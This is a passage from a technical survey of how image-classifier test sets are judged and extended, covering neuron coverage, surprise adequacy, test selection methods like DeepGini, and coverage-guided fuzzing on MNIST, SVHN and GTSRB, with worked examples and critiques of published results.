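Neither SVHN nor GTSRB was among the ten datasets, and there seems to be no published count of wrong labels for either. A good classifier will disagree with most wrong labels unless it has learned the same mistakes. The SVHN record holder disagrees with the labels of 258 test images, or about 1 percent, so the test set probably doesn't have many more wrong labels than that.

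It is unlikely that any of the 421 signs in the GTSRB test set has the wrong label. The dataset's makers labelled signs in the original video, and all 30 pictures of a sign share one class, so a good classifier would get about 30 test images wrong for each mislabelled sign. The best reported network makes about 13 errors in total. The remaining errors on GTSRB are therefore mostly real mistakes, which makes the last tenths of a point more meaningful there than on MNIST, but the small number of signs makes them harder to measure.

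## Measuring a test set by neuron coverage and surprise

A larger test set reduces the margin of error in a score, but it may still leave much of a classifier's behaviour untested. Software-testing researchers have tried to use the network's activations, the numbers its neurons output for each image, to measure how much. Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy can both be computed on unlabelled images, because neither depends on whether the classifier's answers are right.

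### Counting neurons, sections and boundaries

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017, along with a testing tool called DeepXplore. They count a neuron as covered if at least one test image drives its activation above a threshold. Neuron coverage is the fraction of the network's neurons that are covered.

A year later, Ma and colleagues proposed several finer criteria under the name DeepGauge. These use each neuron's lowest and highest activations on the training images. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides the range between the two into k equal sections and computes the share of all neurons' sections that the test images reach. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of regions outside these ranges that the test images reach, where each neuron has one region below its lowest training activation and one above its highest.

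Suppose a network has four neurons and the test set has three images:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range on training images | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Image A | 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Image B | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Image C | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

- Neuron coverage with t = 0 is 3/4, or 75 percent, because only neuron 4 never rises above 0. With t = 6 it is 25 percent, because only neuron 1 gets that high.
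- For k-multisection coverage with k = 4, there are 16 sections. Neurons 1 and 2 each reach three of their four. Neurons 3 and 4 reach only their lowest section, since neuron 3's activation of 5 is outside its range. That makes 8/16, or 50 percent.
- Boundary coverage is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. Of the eight outside regions, the images reach only the one above neuron 3's range.

Boundary coverage could not exceed 50 percent in this network if its neurons are rectified linear units, the most common type, which output zero instead of negative numbers. All four ranges start at 0, so no image could push an activation below its range.

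Studies also differ in how they apply the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, first rescale the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1. If the four neurons above form one layer and each image's activations are rescaled separately, the most active neuron for each image always gets a 1. With a threshold of 0.75, neurons 1, 2 and 3 then count as covered, although neurons 2 and 3 were never strongly active before rescaling.

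### Why a handful of images is enough

A neuron counts as covered if at least one image activates it. Suppose each neuron is active on 30 percent of images, independently of the other neurons. Ten images then leave 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent, of the neurons uncovered, and twenty leave less than 0.1 percent. Real neurons are not independent, but the calculation explains why coverage rises so fast. Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a few training images can be enough for 100 percent neuron coverage.

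Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, computed these measures for the 10,000 MNIST test images on two small networks:

| Measure | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 100% | 96.1% |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.2 | 61.9% | 85.7% |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | 31.0% | 74.0% |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 23.8% | 67.1% |
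| k-multisection coverage, k = 10 | 95.0% | 90.7% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.87% | 0.58% |

The same test set covers between 24 and 100 percent of LeNet-1's neurons, depending on the threshold, and there is no agreed reason to prefer one threshold over another. Coverage also depends on the number of sections, k. One image reaches at most one section per neuron, so 500 images can cover at most 50 percent of the sections when k = 1,000.

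Boundary coverage is very low, as one would expect when the training and test digits come from the same two groups of people.

On LeNet-5, neuron coverage reached its maximum after about a tenth of the test images, while k-multisection and boundary coverage kept rising. Usman and colleagues also built sets of 800 MNIST images, including one with a single randomly chosen digit and another with all ten. Neuron coverage with t = 0 was 100 percent for both, so a tester who relied on it would accept a test set containing only one digit. Of the 14 measures and settings they tried, 11 were highest for the set with all ten digits.

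### Distance-based surprise

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that counting neurons reveals little about any single image. They proposed a score for each image instead, based on how unfamiliar it is to the network. Their distance-based version works like this:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its activations as a vector, often using only one layer.
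2. Do the same for the new image and note which class the network predicts for it.
3. Among the training images that the network puts in that class, find the one with the nearest vector. Call the distance a.
4. Starting from that training image, find the nearest training image that the network puts in any other class. Call the distance b.
5. The surprise is a/b.

Dividing by b puts the scores on a common scale, because some classes are close together (such as 4 and 9) and others are far apart.

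Suppose the vectors have only two numbers. The training set has two 1s, at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and a 7 at (7, 0). The network labels four new images as 1:

| New image | Distance a | Distance b | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| P at (2, 1) | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Q at (2, 3) | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| R at (5, 0) | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| S at (2, 7) | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |

Image R is closer to the training 7 than to either training 1, so the network may well have misread it. Image Q is just as far from the 1s but not in the direction of another class. The two images get the same score because b is measured from the neighbour, not from the new image. Kim, Feldt and Yoo meant the ratio to reflect how close an image is to the boundary between classes, but it does so only roughly.

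They also define a likelihood-based version, the negative logarithm of the estimated density of training vectors at the new image. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, added a third version, based on a distance that accounts for how widely the training vectors spread in each direction. The versions largely agreed with one another.

Computing surprise takes many distance calculations. On MNIST, each new image needs about 6,000 to find its neighbour in the predicted class and about 54,000 more to find that neighbour's nearest image in another class. The 2023 paper tested using only a sample of the training images, a saving that matters most for a dataset as large as ImageNet. Scores from a 10 percent sample were very close to those from the full training set, and computing them was about five times faster.

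Surprise might also help detect leaks, such as those that a random validation split causes in GTSRB. The distance a for a leaked image should be close to zero, so unusually low surprise would suggest a leak. None of the studies described here tried this or used GTSRB.

### From surprise scores to surprise coverage

To rate a whole test set, Kim, Feldt and Yoo choose an upper bound U on surprise and divide the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test image. They need the upper bound because surprise has no maximum, and a very unfamiliar image may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals.

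The result depends heavily on both choices. For the four images above, with surprise scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.4, it comes out as follows:

| Upper bound U | Bins n | Bins with an image | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

With U = 1, image S is out of range and doesn't count, while with U = 8 all four images fall into the first bin. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) used U = 2 and 1,000 bins for the distance-based version, and U = 2,000 for the likelihood-based one. A surprise coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without its settings, and figures from two studies are comparable only if the settings match.

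Each image fills at most one bin, so near-copies of an image add almost nothing to surprise coverage. This is an advantage on a set like GTSRB's, which has 30 pictures of each sign. But high surprise coverage also requires images spread evenly from familiar to strange, and a random sample of real images is mostly familiar. A test set that is good for estimating accuracy can therefore easily have low surprise coverage.

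### Whether coverage tracks faults

Coverage is useful for judging a test set only if sets with higher coverage expose more faults. The early evidence for this came from adversarial images, which are altered very slightly, in a calculated way, to make a network misclassify them. Ma and colleagues found that adding such images to a test set raised coverage on most of their criteria.

Harel-Canada and colleagues raised neuron coverage to see whether the tests got better. They added a term to two standard methods for making adversarial images. The term pushes the activations within a layer towards being equal, which switches on idle neurons and so raises coverage. They varied the term's strength, the layer it applied to and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, four of which classify MNIST digits.

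For each network, method and threshold, they correlated neuron coverage with the share of images the network misclassified. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. Both strong positive correlations came from the same MNIST network, and a smaller MNIST network of the same type had weak negative correlations in the same two settings. Higher coverage also tended to go with less realistic images (in 44 of 64 correlations) and sometimes with predictions that favoured a few classes.

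Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded that increasing neuron coverage makes it harder to build an effective test suite. This may be too strong, because the term they added to raise coverage interferes with the attack. On average, the attack fooled the network on 65 percent of images without the term, 53 percent with the term at its weakest and 35 percent with it at its strongest. Some of the harm to the test suite may therefore come from how they raised coverage and not from coverage itself. For seven of the eight combinations of method and threshold, the correlation between neuron coverage and fault-finding, averaged over the networks, was between −0.1 and 0.1, which suggests that the two have little to do with each other. They also wrote that neuron coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, but not useless.

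Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, replicated and extended a study by Yan and colleagues, using four datasets that included MNIST and SVHN. They rotated, blurred or changed the brightness of training images and kept the ones that the network then got wrong. If coverage picks out the more valuable tests, retraining on the kept images that raised coverage should make a network more robust than retraining on those that didn't.

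It made no significant difference on any of eleven measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This doesn't prove that the two groups are equally useful, since two p-values were not far above 0.05. The experiment is also indirect, because it measures how well images repair a network rather than how well they expose its faults. Still, some advantage should have appeared if coverage were a good guide to a test's value. Yang and colleagues also found that retraining networks on sets with steadily higher coverage did not steadily improve them.

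Coverage may also rise with any unfamiliar input, whether or not the network gets it wrong. Usman and colleagues replaced up to 10 percent of 1,000 MNIST digits with adversarial ones, and ten of their 14 measures rose. They had no control, so it is unclear whether the errors or just the altered pixels caused the rise. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) added such a control in *Antidote or Placebo?*, a study of language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs that merely contained noise. Coverage did track how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 set-ups, and how evenly they were spread over categories in 30 of 33. Language models are very different from digit classifiers, but the link with variety agrees with Usman and colleagues' finding that most measures differ between test sets with one digit and test sets with all ten.

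Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that nobody should expect coverage and fault-finding to match closely. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug usually covers much less of the program than a large suite that triggers none. Similarly, a test set of only strange images could reveal many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. If so, low coverage may still be a useful sign that something is missing, but high coverage does not show that the tests find faults well.

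The evidence for surprise is better for single images than for test sets. In their first paper, Kim, Feldt and Yoo trained a simple classifier to detect adversarial images from their surprise scores alone, using 1,000 original and 1,000 adversarial images for training and the other 9,000 of each for testing. The best ROC-AUC on MNIST was 100 percent, meaning every adversarial image scored as more suspicious than every original one. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was 94.5 percent. Retraining on adversarial images that covered a broader range of surprise improved accuracy on adversarial images by up to 77.5 percent. The 2023 paper, which added SVHN among other datasets, found that an image's surprise reliably predicts whether the network will classify it correctly.

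None of this shows that a set with higher surprise coverage finds more faults. Kim, Feldt and Yoo reported that, for whole sets, surprise coverage correlates with the older coverage criteria. This is weak support for surprise coverage, because those criteria have since done poorly.

### Stricter criteria and whole layers

Supporters of coverage have mostly replied that neuron coverage was too crude and that a better criterion would work. The finer criteria from DeepGauge are a partial success. Usman and colleagues also hid a backdoor in an MNIST network by training it to answer 7 whenever a white square appears in the corner of the image. Adding images with the square to a test set raised k-multisection and boundary coverage, but neuron coverage did not reveal the difference at any threshold. However, boundary coverage rises whenever activations leave their training range, so it probably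 detects unusual images better than it detects faults.

Sun and colleagues adapted a stricter criterion from the testing of aircraft software. In one version, a tester needs two images that meet three conditions: one neuron switches on or off from one image to the other, the other neurons in its layer stay on or off as before, and a chosen neuron in the next layer also switches. They proved that any test set that satisfies this criterion also has full neuron coverage. They generated image pairs with an optimisation program and covered between 87 and 100 percent of the neuron pairs in ten small MNIST networks. Between 6 and 19 percent of the generated image pairs were adversarial examples. Usman and colleagues applied the criterion to groups of neurons, measured it on ordinary digits and got 0 percent, even with all ten digits present. Two photographs or scans hardly ever differ in this way,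 so the criterion is nearly useless for rating an existing test set.

Another reply was to measure neurons together rather than one by one. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC, short for neural coverage. For each layer, it measures how widely the neurons' activations vary over the test set and how strongly they vary together, then adds up the layers. Users don't have to choose a threshold or a number of sections. Yuan and colleagues also altered 1,000 test images as an adversarial attack would, but too mildly to change the network's answers. They expected a good criterion to rate the full test set of 10,000 images higher than these 1,000, and only NLC rated it higher. They concluded that the other criteria respond to altered pixels rather than to faults.

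Kim, Humbatova and colleagues accept that thresholds are crude, but they show that avoiding them creates a problem for NLC, whose value can fall when images are added to the test set. If two images give a neuron the activations +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more images, with activations +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to ignore any image that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the images. If the tester starts with +5 and −5, the value is 25 and rises to 62.5 when the other two are added. In the opposite order, the tester ignores the second pair and the value stays at 100.

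In experiments by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, the order of the test inputs changed the result by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't know when to stop, and one layer can be so large a part of the sum that the others hardly count. Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped invent surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

### Coverage of the important neurons

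Gerasimou and colleagues argued that most neurons contribute little to a decision, so counting all of them equally makes little sense. Their importance-driven coverage takes these steps:

1. For each training image, start from the network's output and share out the credit for it backwards, layer by layer. A neuron gets more credit if its activation is high and its connection to the next layer is strong.
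2. Add up the credit over the training images and pick the m neurons in one layer with the most. Gerasimou and colleagues used between 6 and 12 neurons in the second-to-last layer.
3. Sort each of these neurons' training activations into clusters of similar values. A statistical score sets the number of clusters.
4. List every combination of one cluster per neuron. Coverage is the share of combinations that some test image matches most closely.

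Six neurons with two clusters each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and 12 neurons give 4,096. Using all 84 neurons in that layer of LeNet-5 would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵, so the choice of m, the number of neurons used, largely determines how hard it is to reach full coverage.

To check that the chosen neurons matter, Gerasimou and colleagues altered the pixels that contributed most to each decision and measured how much the neurons' activations changed. On LeNet-5, the average change was 4.18 for the chosen neurons and 0.93 for randomly chosen ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the same credit-sharing technique picked both the pixels and the neurons. To show that importance-driven coverage helps find faults, they rely on it being higher when the test set includes adversarial images, but Ren and colleagues' noise control casts doubt on that kind of evidence. Importance-driven coverage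 has a more sensible rationale than neuron coverage, but its link to faults is about as uncertain.

### Measuring the images instead of the network

A tester can also measure how varied the images are without using the classifier. Such measures are called black-box because they require no access to the network's activations.

One of them, Test Set Diameter, by Feldt and colleagues, is based on file compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of image x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of x and y joined together, the distance between the two images is

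(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two images compress to 300 and 320 bytes. If they are nearly identical, the joined file might compress to 350 bytes, and the distance is 50/320, or 0.16. If they have nothing in common, the joined file might compress to 610 bytes, and the distance is 310/320, or 0.97.

There are many ways to measure variety, and they give conflicting results. Yuan and colleagues assumed, as most people would, that 10,000 real test images are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies made from only 100 images. But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out that the noisy copies can produce quite varied activations in a network, and they found a counterexample when they measured diversity from those activations.

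Input distribution coverage (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) measures the variety in a test set using a variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns to describe each image with a few numbers, or features. The tester divides each feature into ranges and counts how many combinations of ranges the test images include. With three features, two ranges each and combinations of two features at a time, there are 3 pairs of features × 4 combinations of ranges, or 12 in all. Each image covers 3 of them, one per pair, so full coverage takes at least four images.

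Kim, Humbatova and colleagues describe this measure as strongly correlated with fault detection, a better result than most such measures have had. But because it ignores the classifier, a test set gets the same score for a 1998 LeNet as for a record-holding classifier, although their faults are different. The score also depends on how well the generative model has learned the images. On SVHN, the official test set might score low because of the uneven split between training and test images.

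### Running the measures side by side

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers from October 2017 to April 2025 that use coverage to rate test sets, choose which images to label or guide how a program alters images. They list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. One reason is that the measures come from separate research prototypes, some of which no longer run, so few people have compared many of them on the same network.

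Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with *ADEPT*, a program that takes a trained network and a test set and runs many measures with one command. These include neuron coverage and four of its variants, both original versions of surprise, input distribution coverage and a measure of how well the test images cover the boundaries between classes. ADEPT can also make mutants of the network and compute a mutation score. It saves intermediate results that are slow to compute, such as the activations of the training images, for reuse. It does not include importance-driven coverage. Gerasimou and colleagues abbreviate that measure to IDC, but in ADEPT the same letters stand for input distribution coverage.

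ADEPT makes the measures easier to compare, but Kao and colleagues describe the program without reporting which measures did best. Users also have to choose the settings or accept the defaults. One setting is the fraction of the training images that ADEPT uses to work out each neuron's range. A smaller fraction can narrow the ranges but never widen them, so more test images may fall outside them, and boundary coverage can go up without any change to the test set.

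## Finding and generating images that a classifier gets wrong

Coverage and surprise are indirect ways to judge whether a test set would expose a network's faults. A tester can also look at the images the network gets wrong, but a saturated test set contains few of them. In the 2025 study that introduced latent space class dispersion, Vekariya and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 that scored 98.60 percent on MNIST and a larger network that scored 99.71 percent on GTSRB. The LeNet-5 therefore misclassified 140 digits, an average of 14 per class, and the larger network misclassified about 37 sign pictures, which may show only two or three different signs.

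A comparison of two fault-finding methods on GTSRB could therefore depend on how each handles two or three signs. Correcting all 37 errors would raise the score by only 0.29 points. Researchers have looked for ways to find likely errors quickly, and they also create new errors by altering images that the network classifies correctly.

### Choosing which images to label

Suppose a tester has a large pool of unlabelled images, such as film from a test car, and can afford to label only some of them. It makes sense to start with the ones the network probably gets wrong. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed ranking the images by how undecided the network is. A classifier can turn its scores into probabilities p₁ to p_N, one per class, which add up to 1. The DeepGini score is

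ξ = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

With three classes, it works out like this for two images:

- Probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.64) = 0.34.
- Probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64.

The tester labels the second image first. The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random with these probabilities will differ. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, at 0.67 for three classes and 0.9 for the ten digits. It needs only the network's output, so it takes almost no time to compute.

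DeepGini is poor at finding confident mistakes. If the network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.98 and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, the score is about 0.04, and DeepGini ranks the image near the end.

Feng and colleagues measured how early each method places the misclassified images in its ordering, on a scale from 0 (all last) to 1 (all first). A random order scores about 0.5. For LeNet-5 on the original MNIST test images, DeepGini scored 0.984, distance-based surprise scored 0.658, and neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 scored 0.385, which is worse than random. DeepGini took less than half a second, while distance-based surprise took nearly 20 minutes.

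Feng and colleagues also wanted to show that the images DeepGini picks are good for retraining. Their networks were already so accurate on the original test images that an improvement would not have shown clearly, so they used adversarial images made with four standard attack methods. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, this gave 39,705 images, about four times the size of the original test set. They split the adversarial images in half, added the top-ranked ones from one half to the training set, retrained, and measured accuracy on the other half. They found that retraining on DeepGini's picks improved accuracy more than retraining on those of the coverage measures.

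This is evidence about resistance to four particular attacks, but only weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. The two halves also probably contained altered versions of the same digits. With about four versions of each digit, a purely random split would put versions of about seven in eight digits in both halves.

### One selection cannot serve every purpose

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 ways of selecting images for three purposes: finding errors, estimating accuracy and retraining. They used MNIST, steering angles from a car, Android apps and film reviews. In each case they selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 items and averaged the results, so the average selection had 125. Here are four of the methods on the original MNIST test set, for a LeNet-5 with 98.68 percent accuracy:

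| Selection method | Wrong images found | Groups of similar errors | Error in estimated accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| k-multisection coverage | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| DeepGini | 51.3 | 8.3 | 40.6 |
| Distance-based surprise | 59.8 | 11.8 | 50.6 |

This network gets 132 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. By labelling 125 images on average, DeepGini finds about 51 of these errors, while random selection finds one. But the network's accuracy on DeepGini's selection is about 40 percentage points below its overall accuracy, because DeepGini deliberately selects images the network is likely to get wrong. Random selection gave the most accurate estimates of accuracy on average across the classification tasks, and four methods designed for this purpose did no better.

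Distance-based surprise was best at finding errors, but the likelihood-based version found none on this network, so whether the method works at all can depend on which version is used.

Errors can share a cause, so Zhang and colleagues also grouped the misclassified images by visual similarity and treated each group as one fault. To test this on MNIST, they retrained the network on 85 percent of one group. Accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the rest of that group and 21 points on other groups, so the groups are fairly distinct but not completely separate. The 60 or so errors found using distance-based surprise came from about 12 groups, so even a good selection from a saturated test set exposes only a few distinct faults.

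The ranking of the methods changed little when Zhang and colleagues mixed in altered or unfamiliar images. For example, LeNet-5 scored 92.76 percent on a test set drawn half from MNIST and half from EMNIST. Of the 125 images that distance-based surprise picked from this set, LeNet-5 misclassified about 120, compared with 9.5 for random selection.

The methods are harder to compare by how much retraining on their selections improves accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues measured each gain on the images that the method had not selected. On the original MNIST images, adding randomly selected images to the training set raised accuracy by 0.96 points, and adding DeepGini's selection raised it by only 0.45. But DeepGini's selection included 51 of the 132 misclassified images, so accuracy on the rest could rise by at most about 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 for random selection. On a set in which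 half the digits were adversarial, LeNet-5 started at 50 percent accuracy, and adding randomly selected images raised that by 38 points. As in the DeepGini study, retraining had a large effect only when the researchers had made the test hard.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Selection can only find errors that are already in the pool. Fuzzing produces new ones. In ordinary software testing, a fuzzer feeds a program many slightly changed inputs and watches for crashes, and it keeps the inputs that run new parts of the code as starting points for further changes. The version for image classifiers works like this:

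1. Run the test set through the network and put the correctly classified images in a queue. These are the seeds.
2. Choose an image from the queue.
3. Alter it, for example by adding fog, rain or motion blur, or by changing its brightness or contrast.
4. Run the altered image through the network. If the answer is now wrong, record the image as a corner case and don't use it again.
5. If the answer is still right but the image raises a coverage measure, add it to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
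6. Go back to step 2, until the queue is empty or the search has run for a set number of rounds.

Suppose the seed is a picture of a 50 sign. The program adds fog, and the network still classifies the picture as 50, but the outputs of a few neurons fall outside their training range, so the program adds the foggy picture to the queue. In a later round it adds motion blur to the foggy picture, and the network classifies the result as 80. The program records this result as a corner case, with 50 as its correct label. Nobody has to label it, because the method relies on the assumption that the alterations have not changed what the sign shows.

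In *FuzzInsight*, from October 2026, Vekariya and colleagues ran this search on MNIST, SVHN, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. They combined each of seven coverage measures with each of three rules for choosing seeds on all four datasets, for a total of 84 set-ups, and ran each set-up for 15,000 rounds.

The rule for choosing seeds matters because a search can easily keep altering the same few images. The rule from TensorFuzz, an earlier tool, draws mostly from the newest images in the queue, which tend to descend from the same few seeds. On average, only 7 percent of the seeds led to a corner case. The share was 65 percent with the rule from DeepHunter, another earlier tool, which lowers an image's chance of selection each time the program alters it. It was 78 percent with Vekariya and colleagues' rule, which limits each seed to 100 alterations, including those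 made to its descendants.

On SVHN, the two better rules each produced corner cases from only about 48 percent of the seeds. Vekariya and colleagues suggest this is because many SVHN seeds fail to produce new coverage. There may also have been too few rounds. If each round uses one seed, as their algorithm appears to do, 15,000 rounds can reach at most 62 percent of SVHN's 24,166 seeds.

### Run times and what the guidance adds

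The measures differed greatly in cost. These are the average times for one search over the four datasets, on a single desktop machine:

| Measure that guides the search | Average time |
|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 2 hours 28 minutes |
| Surprise that allows for spread in each direction | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | 18 hours 35 minutes |
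| k-multisection coverage | 52 hours 29 minutes |

The first three are fast because they use only the last layer's activations, while the other two have to track every neuron. K-multisection coverage also checks 1,500 sections per neuron, which took six and a half days on CIFAR-100. On LeNet-5, which is tiny, neuron coverage took about three hours and dispersion just under two, so the difference in speed matters less to someone who works only on MNIST.

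The searches differed much less in their results than in the resources they used. Whatever measure guided the search, the corner cases ended up with similar values on most of the other measures. On MNIST and GTSRB, the search guided by neuron coverage ended with the lowest neuron coverage of all seven. Fog and blur seem to raise most coverage measures on their own. All 84 set-ups used some measure as guidance, so there is no unguided search to show how much the guidance adds, and it may add very little.

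### Retraining on the corner cases

Vekariya and colleagues then retrained each network on the corner cases from one measure and tested it on corner cases from the others. The results below are averages over the measures:

| | Corner cases | Accuracy on them before | Accuracy after | Change on original test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 163,327 | 2.7% | 89.4% | down less than 1 point |
| SVHN | 261,509 | 7.1% | 68.6% | down less than 1 point |
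| GTSRB | 190,984 | 1.1% | 77.9% | down 2.0 to 3.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 923,289 | 0.4% | 85.4% | up about 3.5 points |

On average, accuracy on the held-out corner cases rose by 77.5 points, while accuracy on the original test sets fell by 0.37 points. On the official MNIST test, the old network scores slightly higher than the new one, yet the two give different answers on most of the altered digits. The official test digits contain no fog or motion blur, so a network can become much better or worse at handling such changes without its score moving by more than a few dozen images. This is direct evidence that a near-perfect score doesn't mean the test set would have exposed the classifier's faults.

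Accuracy on GTSRB falls by 2.0 to 3.1 points, a loss that the average of 0.37 does not reflect. The retrained network gets 250 to 390 more images wrong, roughly 8 to 12 times as many errors as before, and would score below the 98.84 percent of the average person in the 2011 experiment. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often a car encounters images like the corner cases, which neither score measures.

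Accuracy on the original test set does show damage to the network's handling of ordinary images. After retraining on corner cases from TensorFuzz's rule, which come from a small number of seeds, accuracy on the original images fell by 21 points on average and by 43 on CIFAR-100. (The 0.37 average evidently leaves these runs out.)

This experiment also leaks test data into training. Every corner case is an altered copy of an original test image, with its correct label, so the network was retrained on foggy and blurred versions of most of the test set. This probably helps it keep getting the originals right, though Vekariya and colleagues treat the original test set as an independent check because they did not retrain on it. On new images from the same source, the loss might be larger than 0.37 points. They could have avoided the leak by taking the seeds from the validation set.

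### Why 3 percent is not the accuracy in fog

The fuzzer records an altered image only if the network gets it wrong, so the "before" column doesn't measure these networks' accuracy in bad conditions. If a network reads 9,600 of 10,000 foggy digits correctly, the fuzzer keeps the other 400 as corner cases. The network's accuracy on those is zero, although its accuracy in fog is 96 percent. The fuzzer also tends to keep altering images that the network still reads correctly until it gets one wrong. To estimate accuracy in fog, a tester has to count the foggy images the network gets right too, as benchmarks with fixed alterations do.

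Accuracy on corner cases should be zero by definition, but it averaged 2.8 percent. One possible reason is that saving the images rounds their pixel values, which could change a few wrong answers back to correct ones.

The same selection inflates the gain from retraining, because the corner cases are images that one particular network got wrong. A second network with the same design, trained only on the same original images but from a different random start, would make somewhat different mistakes and would probably score well above 3 percent on the corner cases. Its score would be a fairer baseline for the 77.5-point gain. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gain would remain against that baseline, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

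The held-out corner cases may not differ much from the ones used in retraining. Vekariya and colleagues made both from the same seeds with the same list of alterations, changing only the measure that guided the search. On GTSRB, their own rule produced corner cases from 83 percent of the seeds. If two searches each use 83 percent of the seeds, at least 66 percent of the seeds must be common to both. A network may therefore learn a sign from a foggy copy in retraining and then recognise a blurred copy of it in the test. The same can happen when a random validation split puts some of the 30 pictures of a sign in the training set and the rest in the validation set.

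The experiment shows that a network can learn to handle a known list of alterations on mostly known images, but not how it would handle an alteration that was not on the list, such as a sticker or low sun behind the sign. Leaving one alteration out of the retraining and then testing on it would be an easy way to find out. Splitting the seeds between retraining and testing would remove the overlap.

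### Whether people can still read the altered images

A corner case exposes a fault only if a person would still give the image its original label. If fog completely hides a sign, no classifier could identify it, so a wrong answer doesn't show how good the network is. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* defines an altered image as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's list. A valid image can look unrealistic, such as a digitally altered dog that anyone would still recognise as an animal.

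Checking that an altered image is valid is not enough, because its correct label may have changed. If an alteration closes the top of a 4, the result may be a valid 9, but the program still uses 4 as the correct answer and records the network's 9 as an error.

How easily an alteration changes an image's correct label depends on the kind of alteration. Some programs change pixels directly, for example by adding noise or a small dark patch. Others change one of the numbers a generative model uses to represent the image, then generate a new image from the result. DeepJanus turns a handwritten digit into a curve, moves the points that define the curve, and draws it again. Moving the points gives clean, natural-looking digits, but it can also directly turn one digit into another.

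Checking by hand is slow, so researchers often use an automatic validator. One, SelfOracle, is a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. It compresses and redraws each image, then rejects it if the copy differs too much from the original. The 2022 study compared SelfOracle and one other validator with 220 human assessors, using images from five generating programs. The validators accepted 84 percent of the images, and their verdicts matched the assessors' on 78 percent. They did worse on datasets with complicated images, and on simple images that looked different from the training set but were readable to people.

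In their 2025 dispersion study, Vekariya and colleagues report that 99.56 percent of their corner cases were valid, according to SelfOracle. There are several reasons to be careful with that number:

- They set the validator to reject only 1 in 10,000 normal images. An altered image has to be stranger than practically every training image before it fails.
- The autoencoder describes each image with 1,024 numbers, which is more than the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. Unless they enlarged the digits first, it hardly had to compress them, so it may redraw strange images quite well.
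- Blurred images are smooth and therefore easy to redraw. Heavy blur can make a 3 look like an 8, and a validator of this kind would probably accept the result.
- The validator does not check the label at all.

Because of the last problem, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* used only human assessors. It split 364 people across 182 surveys, so that two people judged each image. Every survey included one image with an obvious answer to catch inattentive assessors. An image counted as valid or invalid only if both assessors agreed.

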